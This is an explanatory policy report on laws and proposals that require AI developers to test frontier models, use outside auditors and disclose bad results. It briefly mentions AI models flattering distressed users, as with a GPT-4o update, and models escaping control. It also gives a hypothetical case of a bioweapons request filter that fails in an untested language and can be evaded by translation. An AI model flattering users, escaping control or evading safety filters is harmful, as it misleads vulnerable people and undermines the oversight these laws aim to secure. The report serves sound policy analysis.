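Governments can do more than large customers, because they can require every big developer to test its models, give outsiders access and report the results. Several governments passed laws about this in 2025 and 2026, but none of these laws requires a developer to publish every bad result. The main American laws require large developers to write a plan for managing the most serious risks, follow it, and summarise what they find.

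These laws also cover few kinds of harm. Under California's definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control, so a chatbot that flatters distressed users would not count.

### What each law requires

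| Law and starting date | Must the developer test? | Must an outsider test or audit? | What must the developer publish? | Who learns of bad results? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice (August 2025) | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | Usually, if the company has signed the Code | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
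| California SB 53 (January 2026) | It must assess catastrophic risk, by its own method | No | Summaries of its assessments and their results | The public, in summary; the state, after serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | No | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027, audits from 2028) | As in California | Yes, a yearly audit | As in California, plus audit results | As in California, plus the auditor | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
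| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2028 and 2029) | No | No | Nothing | Nobody | None for going without an evaluation |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (October 2027) | No | Only if the developer volunteers | That it is taking part | The verifier | Loss of verification |

The EU has the strictest testing duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, and document the results. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and it can appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

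SB 53 lets developers choose their tests. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it will assess catastrophic risk, and then follow it. New York's law is similar but requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when it became the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended.

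The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The audit can catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but it may not cover tests the developer never promised to run.

California's two newer laws regulate the evaluators instead of the developers. Under SB 813, an organisation can ask the state to designate it as an independent verification organisation (IVO), an approved outside body that assesses AI systems. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 doesn't require anyone to get an evaluation. A register may help customers find a competent evaluator, but it won't bring to light a result that a developer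 doesn't want.

Connecticut will run a voluntary pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) until March 2031. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), each IVO must name the harms it will check for and propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets. It must also report to the attorney general every year.

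### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly audit, which would check only whether they had followed their frameworks. The very largest, with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

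An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. A developer that sees a bad finding first can press for changes before anyone else reads it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO another seven to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy. Violations could cost it up to $1 million a day.

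The developer would still choose and pay its IVO, but the bill gives the IVO a reason to report bad results. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committees on 23 July. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

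The FRONTIER Act grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader US House of Representatives discussion draft that two of the bill's sponsors released in June. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would also require assessments by licensed IVOs twice a year, but for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would protect whistleblowers and restrict state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, and its restriction on state laws has no end date.

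On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an external auditor assess those controls, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

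The signers now have until 31 December to hire auditors, and January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Auditors who report to a board committee could help a worried board member, much as internal auditors do at a bank. But the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe don't include publishing the auditors' findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It is a fair question, though she has an interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

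The government has not been very open about its own testing either. In August it reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it publicly, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

### A safeguard that fails in one language

Suppose an AI developer uses a program to block requests to its model for help with biological weapons. The developer tested the program in 20 languages before releasing the model. Three months later, an employee tries Amharic, which the model supports but nobody had tested, and the program blocks only 30 of 100 dangerous requests. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been harmed.

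In California, the developer would probably not have to tell anyone yet. The 15-day deadline applies to "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe that has happened or a loss of control that injures someone, and not to a safeguard that fails in a test. The developer must publish risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so the result might first appear months later, in summary.

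SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so until the developer publishes the result, it would be legally risky to keep claiming that the safeguard works in every supported language. When it publishes, it may withhold details that would help an attacker, such as the name of the language, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows and keep the unredacted version for five years. It only has to publish a summary, though, and "performance varies between languages" might be enough.

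A developer that had signed the EU's Code would have to act sooner. It must update its report on the model within a reasonable time if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, even if no harm has occurred. It must give the AI Office the new version and can't withhold any of the text to protect a trade secret. The public might still learn nothing, because the developer has to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

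| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, for a signer of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about the failure | The public, in summary | The AI Office |
| When | With the next new or substantially modified model | Within a reasonable time, if the failure undermines the safety case |
| What the developer may withhold | Trade secrets and details that threaten security | Almost nothing from the AI Office, but a good deal from the public |

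The EU rule works better here, but it depends on the developer's judgement. The company could argue that the failure changes little because so few people write in Amharic. That would be a poor argument, since an attacker can use a translation program.

Both laws also let developers list a language as supported without testing the model in it. If the employee had never tried Amharic, the California report could truthfully list the language as supported and contain no bad result. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that developers in Illinois must likewise publish the languages a model supports and the results of their risk assessments. A simple improvement would be to require developers to say which supported languages they tested.

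If an IVO concluded that the failure invalidated its earlier approval, the FRONTIER Act would give it seven days to tell the government. But the bill doesn't clearly require developers to tell an IVO about a new failure unless the IVO asks. It also doesn't require these extra reports to the government to be published, so customers might have to wait for the next six-monthly report.

### When a bad result becomes evidence

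In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A record of the Amharic test could show a jury that the developer knew about the weakness. Government agencies can demand such records too. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the commission was seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards.

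This gives developers a reason to repair flaws, but also to avoid looking for them. Suppose a developer strongly suspects a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. Repairing it would reduce the chance to 0.2%. If the harm happens, the victims will sue, and they are more likely to win if the developer knew about the flaw.

| What the developer does | Chance of harm | Chance of losing the lawsuit | Expected damages |
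|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 1% | 20% | $1 million |
| Tests, but doesn't repair the flaw | 1% | 60% | $3 million |
| Tests and repairs the flaw | 0.2% | 40% | $0.4 million |
| Tests, repairs the flaw and shows the jury an IVO's verification | 0.2% | 20% | $0.2 million |

The repair would prevent $4 million of expected harm. Once the developer has the bad result on file, the repair saves it $2.6 million in expected damages. Before the test, it would spend at most $600,000 on testing and repair together, because it could choose not to test. The probabilities are invented, but the problem arises whenever courts punish known faults much more harshly than undiscovered ones. A legal duty to test would remove the option to skip the test.

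Some companies have their lawyers commission sensitive tests in the hope of keeping the results privileged. Privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so telling a lawyer about a faulty safeguard doesn't make the fault itself privileged. The practice can still keep reports from outside auditors, because showing them a privileged report may end the privilege, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it.

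By contrast, Connecticut's law (last row of the table) lets the developer of a verified model show the court evidence of the verification when someone sues over an injury or property damage the model caused. The evidence must concern a harm the IVO was approved to check. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required can't use the evidence. No developer can use it against the attorney general or a state agency.

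These conditions are well designed, because a developer gets the benefit only if it tells the IVO the truth and fixes what the IVO finds. But developers may choose whichever of the five IVOs has the most lenient definition of acceptable risk. The state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were at fault, but only after someone has been hurt. The state must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, when few lawsuits are likely to have reached a verdict.

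The federal proposals protect the IVO as well. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The argument for this is that a small evaluator could never insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, so few would take the work without protection. The drawback is that a merely careless IVO would pay the victims nothing and would mainly risk losing its licence.

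### Employees who know about an unpublished test

A court or an auditor can ask for a test result only if someone suspects it exists, and often only the staff who ran the test know about it. California prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a bad result may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

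In Illinois, large developers must have an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month and report to directors every quarter. Employees may also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to have an internal channel with monthly updates, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as going beyond California. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions. Connecticut has some in a separate act, Senate Bill 5, which the governor signed on 27 May, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). Pluribus News reports that the act protects employees of frontier companies from discipline if they report catastrophic risks. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of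 the AI Act since August 2026.

A quarterly report to directors would at least have recorded the concerns that OpenAI's testers raised about the GPT-4o update. But flattery is not a catastrophic risk, so these laws would probably not have protected a tester who took those concerns to a regulator.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department in confidence. The Act has no whistleblower section, so an employee whose employer found out about a report would need protection from outside the Act.

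### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

An auditor also needs a way to report on a company that won't hand over the records. Kalkar and colleagues would allow a finding of "insufficient evidence", in a report that separates what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess.

Suppose an auditor plans 20 checks. The company passes 14, fails one, and blocks five of its choosing by withholding the records. Counting only the completed checks would give a pass rate of 93%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

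Kalkar and colleagues set out a procedure for disputes over an evaluator's requests. The evaluator records each request and the reason for it. A company that objects must propose an alternative, such as different data that would answer the same question. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority decides, and any remaining gap goes into the report. The procedure draws on the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms can propose alternatives when researchers ask for their data.

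Missing records are a problem in audits of public software. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer to answer requests for data. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data about its algorithm, and this impeded later audits.

A finding of "insufficient evidence" needs consequences, or companies will prefer it to a fail. Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion if a company denies them the records they need, and the US securities regulator does not accept a listed company's yearly accounts when the auditor has done so. AI customers and regulators could likewise treat "insufficient evidence" as a fail for any high-risk use until the company supplies the records. This would penalise some companies for not supplying records that never existed, so the auditor should say whether the company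 withheld records or had none.

The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to describe any material limit on their access, and developers that refuse to provide necessary information could be fined. But the bill doesn't specify what an IVO should conclude when too much information is missing.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers argue that audits could expose their trade secrets, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's November assessment. Kalkar and colleagues reply that different readers need different amounts of detail. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full report. A business that uses the model would get the findings about its own system, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

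Under most of the arrangements so far, the company decides what is a trade secret. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials and participating state attorneys general challenge a redaction in an IVO's report, and the Commerce Department would have 30 days to rule on the challenge. If METR's assessment had come under such a law, someone other than Anthropic could have read the missing passages and judged whether they needed to stay secret.

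Security is a stronger objection, since evaluators may see unreleased models. The bill would let developers require compliance auditors to work on the premises and limit their note-taking and copying. However, an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to support a finding that the company disputes. Developers would have less freedom to restrict IVOs, because the bill requires security rules for them to be reasonable and narrowly tailored.

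Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A developer that just met the bill's threshold for "very large" would have spent $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If each six-monthly assessment cost $10 million, two a year would add about 0.6% to that annual spending. Nobody has yet carried out such an assessment, so the true price is unknown, and staff time and delayed releases could cost more than the fee. Smaller companies would be exempt from the assessments.

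Businesses also complain about uncertainty and about differences between states. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, lists the IVO pilot among the association's concerns, and Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork. A single federal law would be simpler to follow, but the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. If it displaced the Illinois audits and Congress later weakened the federal ones, states could not easily require their own.

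People also disagree about how precise the rules should be. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses IVOs instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, which he says would soon go out of date. This is a sensible way to avoid a fixed test like the one that failed at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But the bill defines an acceptable risk as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh, and there is no agreed way to measure the risks or the benefits. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same failed safeguard, and the developer would be free to hire the more lenient one.
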